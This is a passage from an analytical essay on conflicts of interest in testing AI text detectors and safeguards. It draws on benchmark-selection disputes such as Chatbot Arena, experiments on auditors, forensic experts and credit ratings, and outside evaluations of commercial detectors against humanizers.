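AI companies have a similar choice. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that outside evaluations of leading AI models typically happen when the developer opts in or pays, so the developer controls the terms. Some evaluators also sell other services to the companies they rank. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses firms such as Scale AI that supply training data and run private leaderboards. A firm that does both for one client doesn't sell evasion, but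 it earns money from both helping to build the client's models and evaluating them, which gives it a reason to design tests that favour those models.

Bolton and colleagues also examined having the issuer pay before it sees the rating, so that the agency no longer earns more by inflating it. The issuer could still hide a rating it dislikes, so they would also require publication of every rating an issuer requests. They warn that an agency paid in advance may do careless work, so oversight of its methods is important. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a comparable change in who pays them.

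### Publishing the best of ten runs

A company can shop for a favorable rating by repeating its own test. Suppose a detector catches 80% of humanized essays, and the company tests it on a fresh sample of about 180 each time. Chance alone will typically move each result by around three percentage points (the standard deviation) in either direction. If the company runs ten such tests and publishes only the best, the published rate will probably be higher than 80%.

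The ten results average about 80%, but the best of them averages about 84.6%. This is because the highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation here is 3 points. Advertising only the best result lowers the stated miss rate from 20% to 15.4%, although the detector hasn't changed. The best of two runs would add 1.7 points on average, and the best of 50 would add 6.7. These figures are illustrative too, but the arithmetic applies to any noisy test. A developer could likewise publish the lowest of ten attack success rates for a safeguard.

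*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) confirmed the effect in a simulation of two AI systems with identical true performance. Picking the best of three versions and reporting its score on the same data inflated the result by 1.5 points. With 50 versions the inflation was 4 points, so a comparison of the two systems was "partly measuring who searched harder". Choosing the winner on one set of test items and reporting its score on another avoids this inflation. Using four times as many items also reduces it, by roughly half.

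Small differences in score can matter a good deal. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) collected the improvements that AI papers claim on tests scored by a language model. Across the 60 comparisons that the study could put on a scale from 0 to 5, the median improvement was 0.28 points, which is about the size of the measurement error, so chance alone could produce a gain that large.

People can also select favourable results without meaning to. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search, with many different instructions. Most models' published scores were above the median score from these tests. According to the paper, a developer may report the instruction that worked best during development without intending to game the test.

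*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for signs of benchmark gaming across the industry and found no statistically significant evidence of it. It compared models' estimated abilities on benchmarks whose results leading developers had published with their abilities on benchmarks those developers had never reported. If developers were tuning for the published tests or reporting them selectively, their models should look better on those tests. This is a useful check on the suspicion that every published score is inflated, but it covers general ability and provides little evidence about detectors or safeguards, which have fewer shared tests to compare.

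### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute over this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models run by LMArena. A visitor enters a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. These votes determine each model's rating. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that billions of dollars of investment were being evaluated based on those ratings.

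Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers tested many unreleased versions of their models on the site before choosing which to release. Between January and March 2025 they counted 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories and argued that only favoured companies knew how much private testing the site allowed.

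To see what a developer could gain, researchers submitted two identical copies of one model without telling LMArena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The team had begun investigating after Cohere's own model seemed to appear in too few contests.

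LMArena disputed much of this. It said in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than it had for xAI or OpenAI. According to Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances*, LMArena also said publicly that developers do not choose the best score to disclose, because only a released model's score appears on the leaderboard.

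This last reply doesn't remove the problem, because a developer that sees the private scores before deciding which version to release has still selected a score, even if LMArena publishes it. Selection works by exploiting differences within the margin of error, so LMArena's point that the two identical copies scored within that margin doesn't help much.

LMArena's answer on the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing and reported it as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that the result depended on how widely the simulated scores varied, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. In its own analysis, LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and found that the gain faded as new visitors voted. New votes are independent of the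 earlier luck, so they gradually dilute it. LMArena also argued that part of any gain is real, because testing helps developers find their better models.

LMArena nevertheless promised to mark some scores as "provisional". If a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, the label would stay until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to go further by publishing every score, with no retractions, and setting a public limit on private versions. Their first demand closely resembles the rule that Bolton and colleagues proposed for credit ratings. No new votes correct a detector company's advertised accuracy, so a lucky result can stay on its website until someone else runs the test.

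### Reputation and liability

A company that exaggerates also risks being caught. In the bluffing example, the detector-only company gains 50 from a false claim, and the company that sells both evasion and detection gains 82. Suppose exposure would cost either company 400 in future profit. The detector-only company will be honest if the chance of exposure is above 12.5%, but the seller of both will be honest only if it is above 20.5%. As in the credit-rating model, concern for reputation keeps a company honest when the expected loss from exposure is greater than the gain from the false claim.

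Exposure may hurt some companies more than others, however. A company like Superhuman would risk a large writing business as well as its detector, and schools that stopped trusting one product might cancel both. That could make it more careful than a small independent company. But news that a detector can't catch its owner's humanizer would be good advertising for the humanizer.

Reputation may also protect buyers only for a while. Bolton and colleagues describe a model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet in which a rating agency builds trust by issuing honest ratings and later exploits it by issuing inflated ones. A good record is less reassuring if the company is about to sell itself, leave the market or earn most of its money elsewhere.

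Meta's experience with Llama 4 shows how misleading results can hurt those responsible once they are exposed. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as the company's chief AI scientist, said the published results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, this came out almost immediately after the release. LeCun said Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. The threat of that reaction did not prevent the misleading results, but it may discourage the next team. These results were also exposed unusually quickly, whereas a detector's failure to catch humanized essays could go unnoticed for much longer.

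Liability adds to the penalty a company faces when its misconduct is exposed. Bolton and colleagues treat lawsuits and new regulation as possible forms of this penalty, and cite the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a severe example for a business that vouches for others. Liability can deter a detector company only if someone harmed by a false claim can discover and prove it. That is easier when the company invented a figure than when it reported a genuine result from the best of ten runs, especially if nobody outside the company knows about the other nine.

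### What a company learns from attacking its own detector

The model can also include the defence that whoever makes AI text is well placed to recognise it. In the original version, without the extra customers, suppose this knowledge reduces the cost of robustness from 50r² to 30r². Raising r by 0.01 still brings the seller of both products a net 0.6, but now costs less than that until r reaches 1, so the company makes its detector fully robust despite losing humanizer sales. If the cost fell only to 40r², the company would choose an r of 0.75, which would close only part of the gap.

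There is good evidence that attacking a detector helps improve it. *DAMAGE* (2025) examines 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools and describes a detector built to catch rewritten text. It reports that the detector withstood a model trained specifically to fool it and also worked on humanizers it had not seen in training. In *DACTYL* (2025), an outside test, Pangram's detector beat the other ready-made detectors by a considerable margin, which the paper credits to Pangram's practice of finding texts that confuse its detector and retraining on them. Such training has limits, since Pangram did badly a year later in Karr and colleagues' test with Undetectable AI.

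A detector company can learn from evasion without selling it, by building its own attacks or subscribing to other companies' humanizers. Shared knowledge therefore gives a company that sells both products an advantage only if selling a humanizer teaches it something it couldn't learn more cheaply another way. It might, because the company can see what real customers submit, which passages they rewrite again and when they stop.

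## Experiments on checkers paid by those they check

Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat filed about 80% fewer false reports of compliance once the factories they inspected no longer chose and paid them. The factories then polluted less. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe the two-year experiment, conducted with the state's regulator, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Like the upfront fee proposed for credit ratings, the reform stopped auditors' pay from depending on a favourable result, but it also added checks on the auditors.

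### How factories bought clean reports

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory picks and pays its own audit firm. Auditors visit three times a year, for about a day each time, to measure pollutants in the wastewater and boiler fumes. They send their report to the factory and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

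The regulator thought the audit reports were useless and gave them only a cursory review, although the rules looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. Factories in the experiment that reported a payment under the usual system paid 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the readings they reported.

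Duflo and colleagues had engineering colleges measure the same pollutants again at a sample of these factories. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found that 59% exceeded the limit and only 19% were in that range. An auditor who hasn't taken a sample has a reason to report a reading just under the limit, because it passes without looking suspiciously good. If the factories had instead cleaned up just enough to comply, the colleges' readings would also have clustered just below the limit.

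### What the reform changed

The researchers randomly chose 233 of the 473 factories for a new kind of audit and left the other 240 under the usual system. Each of the 233 had to accept an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever the audit found.

The colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings in the reformed group, usually about ten days later. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when or where they would happen. The colleges held certificates for a different class of factory, so they would never compete for these audits. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

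Near the end of the second year, the colleges visited factories in both groups, allowing a direct comparison of the two systems. Auditors under the usual system did not know that anyone might check them.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
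| Excess of compliant readings in audits over back-checks, all pollutants | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The last row shows the reduction of about 80%. Auditors working under the reform still reported far more particle readings just below the limit than the back-checks found, so some false reporting remained.

The false reports came from the terms of the work and not just from a few bad firms. Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading in a reformed audit than in a standard one. This comparison accounts for the possibility that more honest firms volunteered for the reformed audits, which paid better.

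About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, a modest reduction given how widely readings varied. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty factories under the usual system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping these readings because the factories they came from had records of violations and their other samples were also well above average.

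The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made the reductions and most of them still exceeded the limit. These factories also risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported their pollution accurately. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when its own inspectors found pollution of less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when they found pollution above ten times the limit.

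The reform didn't get more factories to file reports. About 30% of the reformed group filed nothing each year, much as before. Honest auditing doesn't help when companies withhold bad results, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty factories under the usual system were avoiding audits altogether.

### Why the experiment can't show which part worked

Every factory in the reformed group got the whole package, and the sample was too small to test each part separately. The parts also depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings. With back-checks alone, factories could still hire auditors known for leniency. An auditor assigned at random but paid the old price of 24,000 rupees still couldn't afford to do the work.

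There is some evidence about individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling during the first year, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests the bonus made reports more truthful, although something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence for the back-checks is weaker. Under the usual system, audit firms reported more accurately when a college had recently checked one of their clients, perhaps because they realised it could happen again.

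A scheme for AI that copied only the central payment might therefore not produce the same result. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the colleges began colluding with the auditors. They tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300, based on what they call strong assumptions about the harm from pollution.

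### Experts who favour the side that hired them

An auditor who invents a reading knows it is false. Other checkers have to use judgment, and their conclusions can favour a client even when they invent nothing.

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested whether 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists would favour the side that hired them. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers offered the experts free training in two common methods of assessing sex offenders, followed three weeks later by paid work at $100 per file. A retired lawyer met each expert for about 15 minutes, claiming to represent the prosecution in some meetings and the defence in others. All the experts then scored the same three main case files, and only four guessed that the case was a sham.

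One of the methods was the Psychopathy Checklist, on which a score of 30 or more is usually taken as a sign that an offender is dangerous. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the offenders about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The researchers also paired each prosecution expert with each defence expert, as a trial might. The prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs, while ordinary disagreement would produce that result in under 3%. The gap was smaller on the Static-99, a more standardised method.

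Records of real trials show a similar pattern, but they can't establish the cause. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) point out in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* that lawyers may pick experts who already lean their way. Random assignment in the experiment rules this out. The fee was also the same for both sides, although some experts may have hoped for more work from the lawyer. In follow-up surveys, experts accepted that such bias existed but often thought themselves immune. Older experts blamed younger ones, and public employees blamed private practitioners. Not every expert showed the bias, according to UVA Health, the medical centre of the university where Murrie works.

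Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave an ambiguous child abuse case to 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany. Some believed that the defence had hired them, others that the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had. Ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly between these groups. But those hired by the defence gave more weight to evidence against the allegation than those hired by the victim's lawyer did, by about a tenth of the scale's full range.

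Half of the participants had also used a structured method that required them to test each piece of evidence against every competing explanation, but it made no significant difference. Otzipka and Volbert describe two earlier studies that used the same letters from the defence and prosecution, and only one of those studies produced the bias. A client's influence is therefore less predictable than the 2013 experiment alone suggests, and is probably strongest where the evidence is ambiguous.

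### Paying people to be accurate

Auditors face similar pressure from their clients. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms five cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half that a potential investor had hired them. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

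This difference appeared even though the client was imaginary and paid the auditors nothing. The auditors also had reasons to be careful, since they had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias" and had recently left Arthur Andersen after its collapse. However, their own valuations leaned towards the company by an amount that could be due to chance.

Two laboratory experiments tested whether people could set such a bias aside. Each had 112 participants in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each of them. Everyone read the same report about a company for sale. The agents first advised their clients, then privately gave the experimenter their own estimate of the company's value. They earned a $3 bonus if that estimate was within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation.

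In the first of these experiments, the experts had valued the company at $14 million. The sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Both groups had a reason to correct any bias they knew about. They suspected some, but thought it had moved their estimates by less than $1 million on average. Their average estimates were actually $3.6 million and $4.2 million away from the experts' figure.

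Moore and colleagues also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a flat fee, some earned more when their client got a better price, and others could win future business. The private estimates did not differ significantly between these groups. But with only about nine agents for each combination of side and payment, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the next experiment every agent received a flat fee and a gap of about $5 million remained, so having a side was enough to bias agents who gained nothing from the outcome.

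The buyers and sellers in that experiment also gave private estimates, and they are a closer parallel to a developer testing its own safeguards. They too earned money for accuracy, but the sellers' estimates averaged $18.4 million and the buyers' $11.0 million, a wider gap than the one between their agents. Moore and colleagues do not report whether the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

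Participants may also have kept to their earlier public figures to look consistent. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that working professionals would feel the same pressure more strongly. A company that has already advertised a detector's accuracy would face that pressure when it ran its next test.

### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

The rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging the issuers instead. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier, as Jiang and colleagues explain, so in the years between, both agencies rated the same bonds while Moody's charged issuers and S&P charged investors.

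Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used Moody's ratings as a benchmark for S&P's. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, but rose to match them once issuers paid. The increase was limited to bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, because the expected fee was higher or the bond was riskier. If S&P had become more generous in general, its ratings of other bonds should have risen as well.

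Nobody assigned the payment system at random in this natural experiment, and something else at S&P might also have changed in 1974. A comparison with Moody's also doesn't establish which agency was right. S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid it, too lenient when issuers did, or both. In a later study cited by Duflo and colleagues, Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

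A rating paid for by its users can still be biased, because users have interests too. In an experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants' ratings leaned towards the position of the investor paying for them. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors who might scrutinise the result. If schools paid for tests of AI detectors, a tester might similarly favour the results the schools wanted, though it would have less reason to please the detector companies.

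### When disclosure makes advice worse

A company could also keep its conflict of interest and tell customers about it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people did not discount biased advice enough even when they knew about the adviser's conflict, and that advisers could become more biased after disclosing it.

Cain and colleagues gave two reasons for the second result. An adviser who has warned the customer may feel morally free to exaggerate. The adviser may also exaggerate strategically, expecting the customer to discount the advice. Disclosure can therefore backfire even when buyers take some account of it. Suppose a detector catches 80% of humanized essays and its seller would normally claim 90%. After disclosing that it also sells a humanizer, the seller claims 96%. If buyers subtract three points for the conflict, they will believe 93%, which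 is further from the truth than the usual claim of 90%.

A follow-up paper by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), examined both motives in further experiments. Deck and Tracy then added reputation as a factor in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*. Their advisers told clients about the value of different jars of coins and had an interest in making one jar seem more valuable. Deck and Tracy conclude that compulsory disclosure can make a conflict worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

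In some other laboratory experiments, feedback, penalties and professional norms softened the bad effects of disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge these results in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, but doubt that they apply outside the laboratory, because the experiments tend to make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. A school that knows Superhuman sells both a detector and a humanizer is aware of the conflict, but it can't be sure that the company is lying, and it doesn't know how much, if anything, to subtract from an accuracy figure.

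### Dishonesty and unnoticed bias

Much of the false reporting in Gujarat must have been deliberate. So many false readings just below the limit could hardly have been accidental, and the same audit firms reported more accurately when their pay and the risk of a check changed. The bias in Moore's laboratory experiments was probably mostly unnoticed, since people gave up money by failing to correct it. The forensic experts may not have noticed theirs either, although their denials are weak evidence because a dishonest expert would also deny being biased. The advisers in Cain and colleagues' study seem to have exaggerated partly on purpose. The bond ratings show the effect of a payment system but not what the analysts believed.

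These differences affect which remedies are likely to work. Back-checks and accuracy bonuses can deter people from hiding what they know, but the failure of the $3 bonus suggests that they do less for people who sincerely misjudge a case. $3 is a small reward, though, and a professional with a contract at stake might try harder. The structured method in the German experiment required more careful reasoning but did not reduce the bias either.

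Moore and colleagues conclude that removing the checker's allegiance may be the only way to eliminate this kind of conflict. Random assignment alone doesn't remove allegiance, since Murrie's experts favoured the side they worked for even though it was chosen at random. In Gujarat, random assignment came with a payer that had no stake in whether a particular factory passed. The German experiment also included a neutral client, the court. The participants hired by the court weighed the evidence in a way that fell between the participants hired by the two sides, but they did not differ significantly from either group, so this only hints that neutral hiring helps.

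### Applying the findings to AI

The back-checks in Gujarat worked because the colleges and the auditors measured the same thing. They used the same technology and procedures at the same point in the factory, and compared the result with a legal limit. Two honest testers of an AI safeguard, however, could get very different attack success rates by using different attacks, numbers of tries or judges. Detectors have a similar problem, since a new humanizer may defeat a detector that passed last month's test. So a gap between the company's figure and an outsider's would be much weaker evidence of dishonesty than a gap between two pollution readings.

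An outsider could still rerun a company's detector on the same texts, or grade the same stored responses from its model. That would expose invented figures but not a misleading choice of test. In the earlier example of a thousand essays, a back-check would confirm that the detector was 98.8% accurate on a set with no humanized essays. To be useful for AI, a back-check would need to cover what the company left out, or use test items chosen by someone else.

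Deciding whether a model's response counts as a successful attack often takes judgment, more like scoring an offender than reading a gauge. Unnoticed bias may therefore be at least as large a problem as lying, especially when a developer's own staff do the grading. To limit this bias, graders could work without knowing which company's model produced a response or who was paying for the test. None of these experiments tested that safeguard, but it follows from the forensic result, where experts' scores differed because of who they believed had hired them.

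Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. Between 34 and 42 firms worked on the audits each year, and more wanted to join the reformed group than the researchers could use. Few organisations, however, can evaluate the most advanced AI models. An evaluator assigned at random to one developer this year might need work from the same developer next year, so it would still have a reason not to offend it. It may also need months to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex work such as financial auditing. Evaluators would then have to learn new systems less often, but they would have more time to become attached to the client.

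Finally, Gujarat had a regulator that could act on the reports. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from the impact-evaluation funder 3ie, notes that the regulator approved the reforms and took part in the study. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities at about 10% of the factories. A school that learns its detector misses most humanized text can cancel the subscription, but it can't make the company improve the product. More honest reports about AI safeguards would likewise change developers' behaviour only if customers or governments were prepared to act on bad results.

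## Text detectors: sellers' claims against outside tests

In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Workado, a company that sold an AI text detector to consumers, of advertising it as 98% accurate when independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Workado settled, and that August the FTC finalized an order setting terms for the company's advertising. Most disputes over detectors don't end with a regulator setting such terms.

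Workado had said it developed the detector using blog posts, Wikipedia entries and other varied material. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing, but customers submitted marketing content. The FTC alleged that Workado lacked adequate evidence for the 98% figure across the kinds of text it claimed to cover, which didn't require proving that the company had invented the figure.

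The 53% figure is ambiguous because the analysis applies it to "non-academic AI-generated text". If the test included only AI text, the detector missed 47% of it, and the figure doesn't measure how often it wrongly flagged human writers. In that case, the figure doesn't fully support a senior FTC official's comparison of the detector to a coin toss, which would also flag half of human writers.

The order bars Workado from making claims about how well any AI detection product works unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. Workado must keep that evidence, post a description of it within a day of making a claim, email eligible customers about the settlement, and send the FTC compliance reports. The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions. Each violation could cost Workado up to $53,088, but none of the order's nine provisions requires it to pay anything for the original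 claim.

Workado was formerly called Content at Scale AI, which suggests that it also produced AI writing. The FTC's analysis describes only the company's detector, so it doesn't establish whether Workado also sold text meant to pass detectors. The case shows that a detector company can badly overstate its product's accuracy, but it isn't evidence about companies that sell both detection and evasion.

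### The Chicago test of four detectors

Jabarian and Imas, the economists who measured the trade-off between false accusations and missed AI text, tested detectors on human passages written before 2020. Half were excerpts from novels. The rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés, and reviews of restaurants and Amazon products. Four AI models wrote passages of similar length on the same subjects. The test included no student essays, although schools are among the detectors' main customers.

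They tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, Originality.ai and GPTZero) and RoBERTa, an open-source classifier trained on the output of GPT-2, a much older model. They applied the same fixed cut-offs to every detector. They also chose a separate cut-off for each detector and type of writing, to maximise the share of AI text caught minus the share of human text flagged.

| Detector | Human text flagged, cut-off 0.5 | AI text missed, cut-off 0.5 | AI text missed, tuned cut-offs | AI text missed after StealthGPT |
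|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1–3% | 0–2% | 0–5% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 3–37% | 0–4% | 2–21% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–3% | 0–7% | 26–77% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–2% | 0.5–51% | 15–95% |

The ranges in the third column cover the four AI models, and those in the last two columns also cover the six types of writing. RoBERTa missed little AI text at the fixed cut-off only because it flagged nearly everything.

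Tuning the cut-off helped Originality.ai most. At a cut-off of 0.5 it missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4, but with tuned cut-offs it never missed more than 4.5% of any type of writing. The best cut-off was 0.0032 for novels and 0.72 for résumés. Jabarian and Imas tuned the cut-offs on the same passages they used to measure the errors, to give each detector its best chance. A school would need its own texts of known origin to do the same, and its results on new texts would probably be somewhat worse.

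The study's main finding, that only Pangram could meet a strict limit on false accusations and still catch AI text, also depends on the limit chosen. At a limit of 0.5%, GPTZero missed all the AI text. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of human passages at every fixed cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9, so it could meet the limit only by flagging nothing. At a limit of 1%, it missed between 0.2% and 2.9% of AI text and beat Originality.ai on three of the four AI models. Pangram came first at both limits.

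Two University of Chicago centres and a Google research programme funded the work, and both economists declared that they had no conflict of interest. Pangram's home page has carried praise from Imas, who called it better than other detectors "by a country mile". He may have been describing what he found, and an endorsement is not evidence of payment. But it doesn't give buyers a second independent opinion, because Imas also co-wrote the study.

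### A detector company studies humanizers

Elyas Masrour, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, who wrote *DAMAGE*, all worked at Pangram. They examined 19 tools, including Grammarly and QuillBot, and used basic one-month subscriptions to collect rewritten text for training a new detector. They then compared the detector with GPTZero and two research detectors on academic writing.

When each detector's cut-off was set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of human essays, GPTZero caught 99.7% of plain AI text but only 60% of humanized text. Pangram's new model caught 98.3% of the humanized text. Jabarian and Imas later found a similar weakness in GPTZero using StealthGPT, one of the same humanizers, which is good reason to believe the finding about GPTZero.

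The paper describes its model's false positive rate as low, but an appendix shows that the rate rose as the model got better at catching humanized text. At the default cut-off, a version that had not trained on humanized text caught 73% of it and wrongly flagged 0.27% of human essays. The final model caught 97% and wrongly flagged 3.4%. In 1,000 honest essays, false accusations would rise from about 3 to 34. GPTZero, at its own default, wrongly flagged 1.5% of human essays but caught only 35% of the humanized text.

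Pangram's researchers published the unfavourable false positive rate, and the company's interest in the result doesn't make these measurements false. That interest matters more where the researchers could reasonably have chosen differently. They compared a research model they had just built with a competitor's commercial product. They trained their model only on the humanizers that produced the most fluent text, because a reader would find that text hardest to spot. Training on the other humanizers as well increased false positives further.

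That left out Undetectable AI and WriteHuman, whose writing the paper placed in its lowest tier. Undetectable AI later defeated Pangram in the study by Karr and colleagues, and WriteHuman was the most evasive of the 11 tools on the leaderboard that Wang and colleagues examined. Both products may have improved since *DAMAGE*, but the paper's evidence of robustness came mainly from other humanizers.

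For Undetectable AI alone, reported detection rates range from nearly all of its output to almost none. In August 2025 Pangram said it caught 90.3% of the tool's output. A year later, Pangram caught almost none in Karr and colleagues' test. But on the October 2026 leaderboard, Undetectable AI was the easiest of the 11 tools for commercial detectors to catch. Karr and colleagues used the tool's "Doctorate" setting on scientific abstracts, whereas the leaderboard used essays, emails, marketing copy and other everyday writing. A claim to catch a particular humanizer therefore means little without the date, the tool's setting and the kind of text.

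### How RAID ranks detectors

RAID is a public benchmark of more than 10 million documents, with a leaderboard that ranks detectors. Liam Dugan, Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues created it, with some funding from a US intelligence research agency. The University of Pennsylvania's engineering school presents it as the first standard test for detectors.

To join the leaderboard, a company downloads the test documents without the labels showing which are AI-generated. It runs its own detector on them and submits the scores. An automated program compares the scores with the hidden labels, sets a cut-off score that gives an acceptable false positive rate (5% by default), and calculates the detector's accuracy at that cut-off.

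The hidden labels stop a company from submitting the right answers. But the company runs the detector itself, and there is no way to confirm from the published procedure that it ran the version its customers use. The default false positive rate would also mean 50 false accusations per 1,000 honest essays, far more than a school could accept. A detector could do very well at that rate and still miss a lot of AI text at the much stricter cut-off its customers get.

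The AI models in RAID are old, with GPT-4 among the newest. Companies can also train their detectors on RAID's labelled training set. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a report on a contest that used RAID, notes that the training data covered every AI model and type of writing in the test set. Pangram and Leidos, a defence contractor, won with 99.3% on ordinary text and 97.7% on text altered to fool detectors. In *DAMAGE*, Pangram researchers acknowledge adding a little of RAID's training data to their own. The rules allow this, but it makes a high RAID score a weaker guide to performance on newer models.

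RAID tests detectors against attacks such as paraphrasing, synonym swaps, misspellings and invisible characters, but not against commercial humanizers. A high rank against these attacks therefore doesn't show that a detector can catch text rewritten by Undetectable AI or WriteHuman.

Grammarly (2026) announced in February that its detector ranked first on RAID, and Grammarly's *Best AI Detectors in 2026* (2026) still cited the ranking in late October. A software company's blog post, *Grammarly AI Detector Review 2026* (2026), puts the score at 99.91%. Trinka AI says its own detector ranks first on RAID's academic text, both plain and paraphrased. Both claims could be true, because a detector can lead overall without leading every category. But first place does little to help a buyer choose when scores are this close to 100% on old material.

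### Outside tests in 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on text from newer models. Its human sample was 495 passages by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. When the AI models wrote from a short, plain prompt, no detector missed more than 2 of 297 passages.

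Epoch AI also showed the models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Each detector missed about a quarter of the scientific imitations, or slightly more. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes called a passage a mixture of human and AI writing, which Epoch AI counted as a miss. Counting those verdicts as catches would lower their miss rates to 6% and 9%. The test didn't include humanizers, so asking for an imitation was enough to get some text past good detectors.

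*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found much higher miss rates for Pangram on human-written abstracts that AI had rewritten. Pangram labelled 26.5% of them fully human in the social sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences. The rate varied strongly with the version of the AI model. The study counted Pangram's separate label for AI-assisted text as a detection, so the misses are not just disagreements over whether a rewritten abstract is AI-generated. The journal *PNAS Nexus* lists Pangram among its tools for assessing submissions, and the AI conference NeurIPS used it to screen part of its 2026 programme.

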